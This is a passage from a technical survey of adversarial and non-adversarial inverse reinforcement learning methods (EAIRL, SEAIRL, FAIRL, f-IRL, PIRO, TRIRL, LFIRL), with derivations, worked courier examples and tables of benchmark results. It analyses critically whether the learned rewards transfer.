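w*(a|s) = exp(E[log q(a|s′,s)]) / Z(s), and Φ(s) = log Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all actions. In the corner, the inverse model is certain about each free move (q = 1) and splits its guess between the two blocked ones (q = 1/2 each). Z is therefore 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, and Φ is log 3, as before. The general version also has a temperature β, which Qureshi and colleagues set to 1 in all their experiments.

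Taking logarithms of the formula gives a condition that two networks can learn to satisfy. In a deterministic environment,

log q(a|s′,s) = log w*(a|s) + Φ(s).

Mohamed and Rezende train one network for w and another for Φ by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. They tested the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also compute the exact values, and the estimates followed these closely.

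They use w only to estimate empowerment, and the agent follows a separate policy. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) likewise lists three distributions an agent must learn: the inverse model, w and the control policy. EAIRL has no separate network for w, so its policy has to imitate the expert and approximate w* at the same time.

### The four parts of EAIRL

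EAIRL trains four networks together. In each round, the policy runs in the environment, and the algorithm then makes four updates:

1. The inverse model q(a|s′,s) learns to predict the policy's actions, by minimising the squared error between the predicted and the actual action.
2. The empowerment network Φ(s) minimises the mismatch ℓ = |log q(a|s′,s) − log π(a|s) − Φ(s)|, or its square. Qureshi and colleagues tried both forms and found similar performance.
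3. The reward r(s,a) learns inside AIRL's discriminator, with f(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
4. The policy π(a|s) improves by reinforcement learning on the reward log D − log(1 − D) − λℓ, where λ sets the weight of the mismatch penalty.

The discriminator computes Φ(s′) with an older copy of the empowerment network, which the algorithm refreshes every few rounds to keep training stable. The paper's main policy formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. This is probably a mistake, since the surrounding text describes minimising ℓ and the appendix subtracts the penalty.

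In AIRL, the discriminator's loss trains both the reward and the shaping function, whereas in EAIRL it trains only the reward r. The other three networks learn from the policy's trajectories, so Φ receives information about the expert only through what the policy has learned to imitate.

Qureshi and colleagues give two reasons why empowerment should help. A policy trained only to match a small set of demonstrations may copy them too narrowly, leaving the discriminator little other data from which to learn a reward. They expect a policy that is also trained to increase its influence over its environment to behave more generally. They also argue that AIRL gains little from reward shaping because it puts no structure on h, whereas a meaningful potential would guide learning.

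### What the experiments found

Qureshi and colleagues repeated the two continuous transfer tests from the AIRL paper, the maze with a moved wall and the ant with two disabled front legs, which they call the "crippled ant". The scores are means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze | Crippled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
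| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| True reward (expert) | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

On the ant, EAIRL reached 81% of the expert's score, nearly double the score of state-only AIRL. The gap is several times the standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with five seeds. State-only AIRL reached 41% of the expert's score, as it did in the original AIRL paper, so Qureshi and colleagues don't seem to have run a weak version of it on this test. EAIRL's advantage was smaller in the maze, where it closed about a third of the gap between state-only AIRL and the expert.

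For imitation without a change of environment, each method received 20 demonstrations. The table shows average scores, again over five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,139.8 | 935.1 | 76.2 | −100.1 |
| GAIL | 1,880.1 | 738.7 | 50.2 | −116.0 |
| GAN-GCL | −189.9 | 16.7 | 15.8 | −578.2 |
| AIRL, state-action | 1,826.3 | 645.9 | 49.5 | −118.1 |
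| AIRL, state-only | 121.1 | 271.3 | 33.2 | −134.8 |
| EAIRL | 1,870.1 | 641.1 | 49.6 | −116.3 |

EAIRL, GAIL and state-action AIRL imitated the expert about equally well, although GAIL was clearly ahead on Ant. State-only AIRL did badly, which Qureshi and colleagues take as further evidence that rewards must depend on actions. In the original AIRL paper, however, it reached 49% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 71% on Ant, compared with 6% and 29% in Qureshi and colleagues' experiments. Fu and colleagues gave it 50 demonstrations instead of 20, which may account for part of the difference.

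The imitation scores also provide little evidence about empowerment. Qureshi and colleagues set the weight of the mismatch penalty, λ, to 1.0 when learning rewards for transfer, but to only 0.001 in the imitation tests to speed up convergence. With a weight that small, EAIRL's policy trains almost like AIRL's.

The transfer results don't show which part of EAIRL helped. EAIRL makes two changes to state-action AIRL. It no longer trains the potential as part of the discriminator, and it adds a penalty to the policy's reward. The table has no version with only one of these changes. The settings also differed, because the baselines ran with the hyperparameters suggested in their own papers. The published code, *inverse rl*, includes instructions for the ant experiments but not for the maze.

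### What EAIRL's reward converges to

The case for EAIRL's transferable reward depends on what r has learned by the end of training. Let r* be the true reward and V* the expert's soft value function, and assume deterministic dynamics. As in AIRL, the discriminator is at its optimum when f equals the expert's advantage:

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = r*(s,a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

Solving for the learned reward gives

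r(s,a) = r*(s,a) + γ[V*(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V*(s) − Φ(s)].

So r is the true reward plus shaping, with V* − Φ as the potential. The shaping disappears only if empowerment equals the value function up to a constant, which there is no reason to expect. Empowerment depends only on the dynamics, whereas V* also depends on the reward. If the courier's reward for the highway rose from 2 to 200, the value of the junction would rise by about 198, but its empowerment would stay at zero because both roads out of the junction lead to the customer.

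For the soft-optimal courier, the depot has an empowerment of log 2 = 0.69, since its two roads lead to different places, and the junction and the customer have none. EAIRL then learns the following rewards:

| Step | True reward | Advantage | EAIRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to junction | 0 | −0.28 | 0.41 |
| Back road | 1 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Highway | 2 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Village road | 0 | −2.13 | −2.13 |

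EAIRL's reward is the advantage with 0.69 added at the depot. Both choices there get the same addition, so the back road still has a lower reward than the drive to the junction, contrary to the true rewards.

The table uses the greatest possible empowerment, but the network may learn a smaller value. With the squared form of ℓ, the best Φ(s) is the average of log q − log π over the policy's actions. That average is the lower bound on mutual information for the current policy, not for the best w. For the soft-optimal courier at the depot, it is 0.56 instead of 0.69. The 0.56 is the entropy of the courier's choice at the depot, so Φ includes the current step's entropy term from the soft value function, but no rewards and nothing from later steps.

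In state-only AIRL, g depends only on the state, which forces h to become the value function under the theorem's conditions. EAIRL's r can also depend on the action, so for any potential Φ, some r makes the discriminator optimal, and no amount of expert data would correct a wrong potential. In their survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) similarly object that AIRL's h should recover the value function, which by definition differs from empowerment.

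At the fork from the AIRL section, EAIRL's reward fails in the same way as AIRL's state-action reward. The fork has an empowerment of 0.693, while the goal and the dead end have zero because the only action available in each is the one that ends the episode. EAIRL therefore learns a reward of −0.313 + 0.693 = 0.380 for going left, towards the goal, and −1.313 + 0.693 = −0.620 for going right, towards the dead end. If an engineer swaps what the two actions do, a new policy trained on this reward again reaches the goal only 26.9% of the time. Adding the empowerment terms back in the new environment would not help, because the goal and the dead end still have equal empowerment.

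This calculation assumes that the policy ends up matching the expert. Chen and colleagues object that AIRL's proof takes this assumption from the original paper on generative adversarial networks, although AIRL trains on a different objective. EAIRL's penalty makes an exact match even less likely. If the policy doesn't match the expert, r also contains the policy-dependent term that appears in AIRL's f before convergence.

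The result rules out a guarantee, but EAIRL can still do well in a particular environment. The potential does not easily explain its scores, however. On an open floor, the grid robot's one-step empowerment is 1.386 almost everywhere, and a potential that barely varies contributes almost nothing to the shaping. The same probably holds for a point moving through most of a maze. EAIRL's reward in the maze should then be close to a plain advantage and transfer about as badly as state-action AIRL's, which scored −19.28, but EAIRL scored −7.01. Some other part of the method must have helped, and the penalty on the policy is the obvious candidate.

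### Does the policy maximise empowerment?

Qureshi and colleagues state that their policy imitates the expert and also maximises empowerment. The argument in their appendix uses the absolute form of the mismatch, ℓ = |δ|, where

δ = log q(a|s′,s) − log π(a|s) − Φ(s).

They assume that δ is positive, set λ to 1 and substitute ℓ into the policy's reward. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, whose weight they adjust separately, the part that contains Φ is then

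γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Φ(s) = γΦ(s′).

The penalty has cancelled the −Φ(s) of the shaping term. What remains is a bonus for moving to states with high empowerment.

If δ is negative, however, ℓ equals −δ, and the same substitution gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) − 2Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, ordinary shaping adds up to a value that depends only on the start and end states. The extra −Φ(s) therefore penalizes every visit to a state with high empowerment, which is the opposite of what the appendix concludes.

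The value of Φ(s) that minimises absolute error is the median, so once the network has fitted Φ, δ is positive for about half of the policy's actions in a state and negative for the other half. The bonus and the penalty therefore cancel on average. δ could be positive everywhere only if Φ were too low in every state, which the second update is meant to correct. The cancellation in the appendix also requires λ = 1. The imitation tests use λ = 0.001, which makes the terms in Φ almost pure shaping.

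The penalty also encourages the policy to spread its visits evenly over the possible outcomes, whether or not those outcomes have high empowerment. It is zero only when log q − log π is the same for every action in a state, which is the condition for π to equal w*. At the depot, the next state always reveals the courier's choice, so the policy meets this condition only by taking each road half of the time. At the junction, both roads lead to the customer, so any mixture meets it once the inverse model has adapted to that mixture.

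This pulls the policy away from an expert who prefers some outcomes to others, much as the entropy bonus does in GAIL. It could still improve the reward, because a policy that tries more outcomes gives the discriminator more varied behaviour to score. Yoon and colleagues later saw such an effect in diffusion models, but it remains a conjecture for EAIRL. Testing it would require running state-action AIRL once with only the penalty added and once with only the new potential.

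### Situational empowerment for several tasks

EAIRL learns one reward for one task. Many robot tasks consist of stages with different aims, such as reaching for a block, grasping it and carrying it to a target. Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made each part of EAIRL depend on a sub-task variable c. They define situational empowerment as

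Φ(s,c) = max_w I(a; s′|s,c),

the greatest mutual information between action and next state, given both the current state and the current sub-task. The lower bound carries over with c added to every condition, and the inverse model guesses the action from s, c and s′. The function inside the discriminator becomes

f = r(s,a,c) + γΦ(s′,c′) − Φ(s,c),

where c′ is the next sub-task.

The demonstrations don't come with sub-task labels, so the method, SEAIRL, needs a fifth network to infer them. Yoo and Seo train this network before the others, as part of a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data into a small code and reconstruct the data from that code. The code for each step serves as its sub-task. During adversarial training, the policy receives an extra reward when the fifth network recognises the intended sub-task from the behaviour, which discourages the policy from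 ignoring the sub-task. This component comes from directed-information GAIL (DIGAIL), an earlier extension of GAIL that infers sub-tasks but has no explicit reward function.

Yoo and Seo compared SEAIRL with GAIL, DIGAIL and EAIRL. For Hopper and Walker, they treated the phases of each gait as sub-tasks. In Fetch, a robot arm must lift a block and carry it to a target. MT10 has ten manipulation scenarios, each with 50 random arrangements of the object and the goal. They averaged the results over 100 episodes.

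| Task and measure | GAIL | DIGAIL | EAIRL | SEAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, return | 3,605 | 3,632 | 3,616 | 3,631 |
| Walker, return | 7,128 | 7,263 | 7,339 | 7,213 |
| Fetch, success rate | 46% | 73% | 82% | 97% |
| MT10, success rate | 14% | 46% | 43% | 82% |

The four methods performed nearly equally well on the walking tasks, and EAIRL had the highest average on Walker. SEAIRL had an advantage when the arrangement varied from episode to episode, and its advantage was largest when the demonstrations came from ten different scenarios. Yoo and Seo report that GAIL tended to succeed in only one of the ten.

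For a transfer test, they built an environment called ML5. The methods trained on demonstrations from five scenarios, then had to adapt to five others that combine sub-tasks from the first five differently. SEAIRL succeeded in 98% of episodes, the next best method in 72% and GAIL in 20%. ML5 measures a different kind of transfer from the maze and ant tests, in which the goal stayed the same and the dynamics changed.

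Yoo and Seo credit situational empowerment with bringing the rewards of different sub-tasks to a similar scale, so that no single sub-task dominates training. They show samples from MT10 in which the rewards became comparable. But their comparison between methods can't separate the effect of empowerment from that of the sub-task variable. DIGAIL has sub-tasks but no reward function, and EAIRL has a reward function and empowerment but no sub-tasks. They don't test AIRL with sub-tasks and an ordinary shaping function, so the gains on MT10 and ML5 may come mostly from telling the policy which sub-task it is in.

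By the same calculation as for EAIRL's reward, r(s,a,c) absorbs any remaining difference between the value function and Φ(s,c) at the discriminator's optimum. Situational empowerment therefore gives no stronger guarantee than EAIRL does that the reward is free of the training environment's dynamics.

### Replication and later use

No one appears to have independently replicated EAIRL's transfer results. Yoo and Seo are the only other researchers who seem to have published experiments with EAIRL, and they did not repeat the maze or crippled ant tests.

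Later studies of transfer have mostly left out EAIRL. On the disabled ant, *f-IRL* (2020) compares its method with GAIL, AIRL and a maximum entropy method. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests both a maze and the disabled ant, but its baselines are variants of AIRL, behavioural cloning and another adversarial method called OPIRL. EAIRL's score of 348 on the ant therefore still comes from five runs by its developers. It isn't directly comparable with scores from papers in which the true reward yields 315.5, instead of 432.7 as in EAIRL's paper.

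Researchers who wanted rewards that depend on actions have since turned to demonstrations from several environments, which can resolve ambiguities about the reward that a single environment leaves. Apart from SEAIRL, no later method seems to use empowerment to recover a reward from demonstrations. Empowerment is still used as a reward itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), for example, uses the variational form as an intrinsic reward that drives an agent to explore, with no expert to imitate.

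## 2018 to 2026: What adversarial training minimises, where it goes wrong, and methods without it

The theory behind GAIL, AIRL and EAIRL mostly describes the end of training, when the policy matches the expert. Until then, the policy is trained on a reward that changes every round, and real runs rarely reach an exact match. From 2018 onwards, researchers worked out what training on this changing reward minimises and where it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Some then stopped training the policy against a discriminator and looked for other ways to learn a reward.

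### Imitation as minimising a divergence

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, each scaled to sum to 1, it is

D(ρ_E, ρ_π) = Σ ρ_π F(ρ_E/ρ_π),

where F is any convex function with F(1) = 0. (F is the "f" of the name, written as a capital here because f is AIRL's learned function.) Choosing F(u) = u log u gives the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is large when the learner neglects something the expert does. Choosing F(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/ρ_E), which is large when the learner does something the expert avoids. If expert couriers take the highway on 80% of trips and the learner on 50%, the forward divergence is 0.19 and the reverse 0.22.

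Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, described the main imitation methods as minimising divergences between expert and learner. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their occupancy measures, and AIRL, they claimed, minimises the reverse KL divergence between them. So AIRL differs from cloning by reversing the direction of the divergence and by also matching how often the learner visits each state.

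To find out which difference matters, they built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL meant to minimise the forward divergence between occupancy measures. They gave each method four expert trajectories, keeping only every twentieth step, and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Task | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
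| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the advantage over behavioural cloning comes from matching the expert's states rather than from the direction of the divergence.

However, it is doubtful that FAIRL's policy updates descend the forward divergence. The reward is −u log u, with u = ρ_E/ρ_π, and its average over the learner's steps is minus the forward divergence. But a policy update holds the rewards fixed. For the courier they are −0.75 for the highway and 0.37 for the other routes, so the update makes the learner take the highway less often, although the expert already takes it more often than the learner does. The paper notes that FAIRL favours places the expert visits slightly less than the learner does, and suggests that the policy closes in on the expert's behaviour from the outside. The experiment still supports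 the importance of practising in the environment, as AIRL and FAIRL do but cloning does not.

### The dispute over AIRL

With the best discriminator, AIRL gives the policy a reward of log(ρ_E/ρ_π). The average of this reward over the policy's own steps is minus the reverse KL divergence, so a policy that maximises the reward minimises that divergence.

*f-IRL* objects that this derivation assumes an ordinary classifier. AIRL's discriminator contains the action probability π(a|s) and not the full occupancy ρ_π(s,a). For it to equal the best discriminator, its odds, exp f/π, must equal ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a). The learner's π cancels, which leaves the formula from the AIRL section:

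f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)].

Until the policies match, f also includes the second term. Suppose the expert is the soft-optimal courier, who reaches the junction on 76% of trips, and the learner reaches it on 50%. The best f for the highway is then −0.13 + 0.42 = 0.29. If the learner overshoots to 90%, the best f falls to −0.30, although the expert's preferences have not changed.

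Neither paper disputes this algebra, but they differ on what f may be. *f-IRL* takes f to be a fixed reward, which cannot change as the learner's policy changes, and concludes that AIRL does not minimise the reverse divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and do not address whether it contains a usable reward.

Including π(a|s) in the formula does not by itself restrict the discriminator, because any D can be obtained by setting f to its log-odds plus log π. If f is flexible enough and fully trained in each round, the policy receives the reward for the reverse divergence. *f-IRL* is right that f is then not a stable reward.

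Nor does AIRL's state-only reward g escape this during training. The extra term depends only on the state, so under the conditions of AIRL's theorem g absorbs all of it:

g(s) = r(s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)] + constant.

An engineer who extracts g too early gets a reward that also favours states the learner visited too little. In practice, the discriminator takes only a few gradient steps per round and often trains on samples from older policies as well, so neither description is exact.

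### Rewards that change how long an episode lasts

The divergence view also depends on how episodes end. Ghasemipour and colleagues equate a policy's total reward with an average over its occupancy measure, which is valid if all episodes have the same length or end with a fixed probability at each step. Many tasks satisfy neither condition. A walking robot's episode often ends when it falls, and a navigation task ends at the goal, so the policy can influence how many rewards it collects.

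GAIL's positive reward, −log(1 − D), can favour longer episodes. At D = 1/2 it is 0.693 per step, so without discounting, an agent that wanders for 100 steps earns 69.3, while one that reaches the goal in 10 earns 6.9. The alternative reward, log D, is always negative and can favour shorter episodes. At D = 1/2, a robot that falls after 10 steps receives −6.9, while one that keeps walking for 100 receives −69.3. AIRL's log-odds reward can have either sign, but early in training it is mostly negative on the learner's own steps, which can also encourage the learner to end the episode.

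A reward can therefore score well on a task just because it has the right sign. A constant positive reward, which contains no information from the expert, is enough to train a robot to stay upright. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* describes such a reward as implicitly building in prior knowledge about the true reward.

As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains, the bias arises because the usual implementations give the time after an episode's end a reward of zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* lets the discriminator learn that reward instead. Every finished episode, the expert's or the learner's, moves to an absorbing state s_a and stays there. If the last ordinary step is T, the return from that step is

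R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and D = 1/2 everywhere, including the absorbing state, the 10-step success and the 100-step wander now both have a return of 69.3, so the constant reward no longer favours either. The discriminator can then give the success a higher return. An expert that finishes in 10 steps spends 90% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, compared with 37% for the 100-step wanderer, so the best discriminator gives that state D = 0.71 and a reward of 1.24 per step, which a policy starts collecting sooner if it finishes sooner.

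The same remedy works with AIRL's discriminator, and it supplies the final-state reward that Gleave and Toyer found missing from AIRL. However, engineers must modify each environment to add the absorbing state, which turns a finite-horizon task into an infinite-horizon one.

### The 2021 ablation

By 2021, researchers had proposed many variations on the discriminator, the reward and the policy optimiser, but had rarely tested them together. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 such choices in one framework and trained over 500,000 agents to compare them. The demonstrations came from both trained policies and people.

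Many of the results confirmed common practice, and some contradicted earlier papers. The most important one for interpreting other experiments is that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. A method tuned only on recordings of a trained policy may do badly on recordings of people. The GAIL, AIRL and EAIRL benchmarks all used trained policies as experts. The warning still applies in 2026 because most tests of the newer methods below also use them.

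*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, also from 2021, automatically tuned several algorithms in a common setup. Its main recommendation, a more radical one, is to consider non-adversarial methods.

### f-IRL: differentiating the divergence

A reward learned without a contest should stay put once the policy matches the expert. *f-IRL* achieves this by treating the reward as the only thing to optimise. For each state-only reward r(s) there is a soft-optimal policy, and that policy visits states with some distribution ρ. The paper derives how the divergence L between the expert's state distribution and ρ changes with the reward's parameters:

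∇L = (1/αT) cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ).

The covariance is over the policy's trajectories, T is their length, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, and h(u) = F(u) − uF′(u). For the forward KL divergence, h(u) is −u. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward along trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does.

At the fork from the AIRL section, the expert reaches the goal on 73.1% of trips. A learner whose reward is zero everywhere reaches it on 50%, so the density ratios are 1.46 at the goal and 0.54 at the dead end. With α = 1, the gradient is −0.231 for the goal's reward and +0.231 for the dead end's, so descent raises the first and lowers the second. Once the goal's reward is higher by 1, the learner also succeeds on 73.1% of trips. Both ratios are then 1, so the first sum is the same for every trajectory, the covariance is zero, and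 the updates stop. The reward keeps the difference of 1.

The theorem gives the exact gradient if the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, but it does not guarantee that descent finds the best reward. The further claim that the reward is disentangled depends on AIRL's first theorem, including its decomposability condition. The implementation only approximates the exact gradient. It trains the policy for a few episodes per round with soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus entropy. It also mixes expert trajectories into the covariance, which biases the gradient until the policy and expert distributions match. A classifier still estimates the density ratio from samples, but the policy never uses the classifier's output as its reward.

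The table shows scores as a fraction of the expert's score, with one expert trajectory. "Plain discriminator" is Ghasemipour and colleagues' version of AIRL, which leaves π(a|s) out of the formula. "Retrained" means that a new policy learned from the finished reward.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Plain discriminator | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
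| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, retrained (average of three divergences) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

f-IRL's reward works for a new policy about as well as for the original one. So does the reward from a modern version of maximum entropy IRL, so the particular divergence seems to matter less than giving the policy an explicit reward to optimise. AIRL failed even after what the paper calls "tremendous tuning". Its baselines all used state-only inputs, which hurt AIRL in earlier experiments too, but the plain discriminator had the same restriction and did far better. AIRL's special formula may be hard to train with SAC.

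On the ant with disabled legs, f-IRL's reward led to a score of 141.1 and maximum entropy IRL's to 145.5, compared with 130.3 for AIRL's and 315.5 for the true reward. The last two scores are identical to those in Fu and colleagues' paper, and the −29.9 given for GAIL is their score for the maze, not the ant. *f-IRL* therefore seems to have copied these baselines, one from the wrong column, so its small lead over AIRL is weak evidence of an improvement.

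### PIRO: limiting each change to the reward

Even without a discriminator, a large change to the reward can make the next policy worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to guarantee that no update makes the demonstrations less likely.

They start from the log-likelihood ℓ of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for a reward r. Up to a constant, it equals the gap between the expert's return and that policy's own return, entropy included. Evaluating ℓ for a new reward would require training a new policy, so they keep the old policy and compute the gap with that, which gives a surrogate ℓ_old. If no reward changes by more than ε, then

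ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − Cε.

The proof assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards and an exactly optimal policy in every round. Under these assumptions, choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side never lowers the likelihood.

The guarantee that the likelihood never falls is weak, because it holds only by making the best choice always to leave the reward unchanged. The surrogate is linear in the reward, so changing the reward by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, so the penalty always exceeds the gain. With γ = 0.99, four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is about 2.7 billion times ε. The paper acknowledges that C makes the updates too small and that procedures of this kind can get stuck. A penalty proportional to ε² could in principle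 give a useful guarantee, because the surrogate and the true likelihood agree to first order.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that grows when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and shrinks when it has changed by less. PIRO also measures the change only on sampled steps and trains the policy with a few rounds of SAC. The proof does not cover this version, so the evidence for it is experimental.

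The scores below are averages over five runs. The methods learned from one expert trajectory for each walking task and ten for Pen, in which a robot hand must turn a pen. ML-IRL is an earlier maximum-likelihood method that takes ordinary gradient steps on the reward.

| Task | Expert | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 991 | 980 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 281 | 470 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
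| Walker | 5,525 | 73 | 244 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 14 | 362 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 2,251 | −1 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Pen | 1,063 | −594 | −65 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO's gain over ML-IRL is modest on the walking tasks, and GAIL beat both on Hopper with a score of 3,536. The f-IRL column should not count for much, because Chen, Zou and colleagues got only 0% to 17% of the expert's score from the method, while *f-IRL* reports 82% to 94% with the same walking demonstrations. They standardised the batch sizes and training steps, which may have put f-IRL and other baselines at a disadvantage.

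The Pen demonstrations come from a dataset of human recordings. PIRO did better on them than any other method but reached only 24% of the expert's score. This low score fits the warning from Orsini and colleagues, although Pen is also a harder task than walking. PIRO takes 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, whereas AIRL takes 5 to 8.

### Trust Region IRL: correcting the reward to fit the policy

PIRO's theory requires an exactly optimal policy for every new reward. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) avoid this by first improving the policy only a little, then adjusting the reward until that policy is optimal for it.

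Each round of their method, TRIRL, starts with a policy π that is soft-optimal for the current reward r. The algorithm first proposes a new reward,

r̃ = (1 − ε)r + εβ log(ρ_E/ρ_π),

where ε is now a step size and β is the weight on matching the expert. It then improves the policy on r̃ without letting it move far from π. If η is the price of moving away, the new policy π′ maximises the sum of

r̃ − log π′ − η(log π′ − log π) = (1 + η) [ (r̃ + η log π)/(1 + η) − log π′ ].

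The right-hand side is an ordinary entropy-regularised problem, so π′ is soft-optimal for the reward (r̃ + η log π)/(1 + η). And because π was soft-optimal for r, log π is its advantage, which is r plus shaping. Up to shaping, π′ is therefore soft-optimal for

r + [ε/(1 + η)] (β log(ρ_E/ρ_π) − r).

This is the proposed update with the step size cut from ε to ε/(1 + η). TRIRL stores this smaller update as the new reward, and the next round again starts from a matching pair.

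If the learner uses the highway on 50% of trips and experts use it on 80%, then with r = 0, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, the proposed reward is 0.69 higher for the highway than for the other routes. The soft-optimal highway share under that reward is 67%, but with η = 4 the policy moves only to 53.5%. TRIRL therefore reduces the reward gap to 0.14, which makes a 53.5% share exactly soft-optimal.

Under these idealised conditions, each round brings the policy's occupancy measure closer to the expert's in reverse KL divergence. The result requires the exact density ratio and an exact solution within the trust region. For any finite β, the policy still ends up slightly more random than the expert. With β = 10, the courier settles at 77.9%, with a reward gap of 1.26 instead of the 1.39 that corresponds to 80%.

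TRIRL still trains a classifier in each round to estimate the density ratio. A better classifier always helps TRIRL, whereas a perfect one in GAIL leaves the policy without guidance. The implementation stores recent classifiers and fits a network to the older part of the reward. The best-performing version also enforces the trust region separately in every state, which departs from the theorem. A version closer to the theory did well on the simpler tasks but poorly on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot.

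Diwan and colleagues tested the finished reward by using it to train new policies in the original environment and in a changed one. Scores are normalised so that 1 is the expert's level.

| Task | Method | Training | Retraining | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
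| HalfCheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (Mars gravity) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (Mars gravity) |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

The retraining column is the most informative. On Hopper, AIRL imitated the expert better than TRIRL, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward did much worse than one trained on TRIRL's. A frozen AIRL reward lost most of its usefulness on three of the four tasks, even though the environment stayed the same. This would be expected if f still contains the old learner's visits, which is disputed, because such a reward is of little use to a new learner. However, AIRL did much worse in the changed maze than in Fu and colleagues' original test, and only some of its runs converged.

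GAIL did poorly with the same trust-region method, so the better optimiser does not explain TRIRL's results. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is determined only up to shaping, like any reward learned from one environment. The HalfCheetah reward already lost most of its value under low Mars gravity.

### Loop-free IRL: reading values from a diffusion policy

All of these methods alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this alternation. Its method, LFIRL, first clones the expert with a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by gradually removing noise. To do this, it learns the score, which is the gradient of log π_E(a|s) with respect to the action and points towards actions the expert is more likely to take.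 If the expert is soft-optimal, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V does not depend on the action, the score is also the gradient of the expert's Q-function with respect to the action.

LFIRL then works in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. It trains a Q-network whose slopes match the score, with an extra term that rates expert actions above slightly altered ones, and computes the soft value V from Q.
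2. It adds an offset b(s) to both functions, because slopes do not determine the level of Q in each state.
3. It trains a reward network on r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Suppose a driver's steering angle a follows a Gaussian distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is −100a, so the first stage recovers Q(s,a) = −50a² + b(s). The data show how much the driver dislikes steering away from 0, but not whether being in state s is good or bad. (This takes the reference policy, from which LFIRL measures entropy, to be uniform, and the entropy weight to be 1.)

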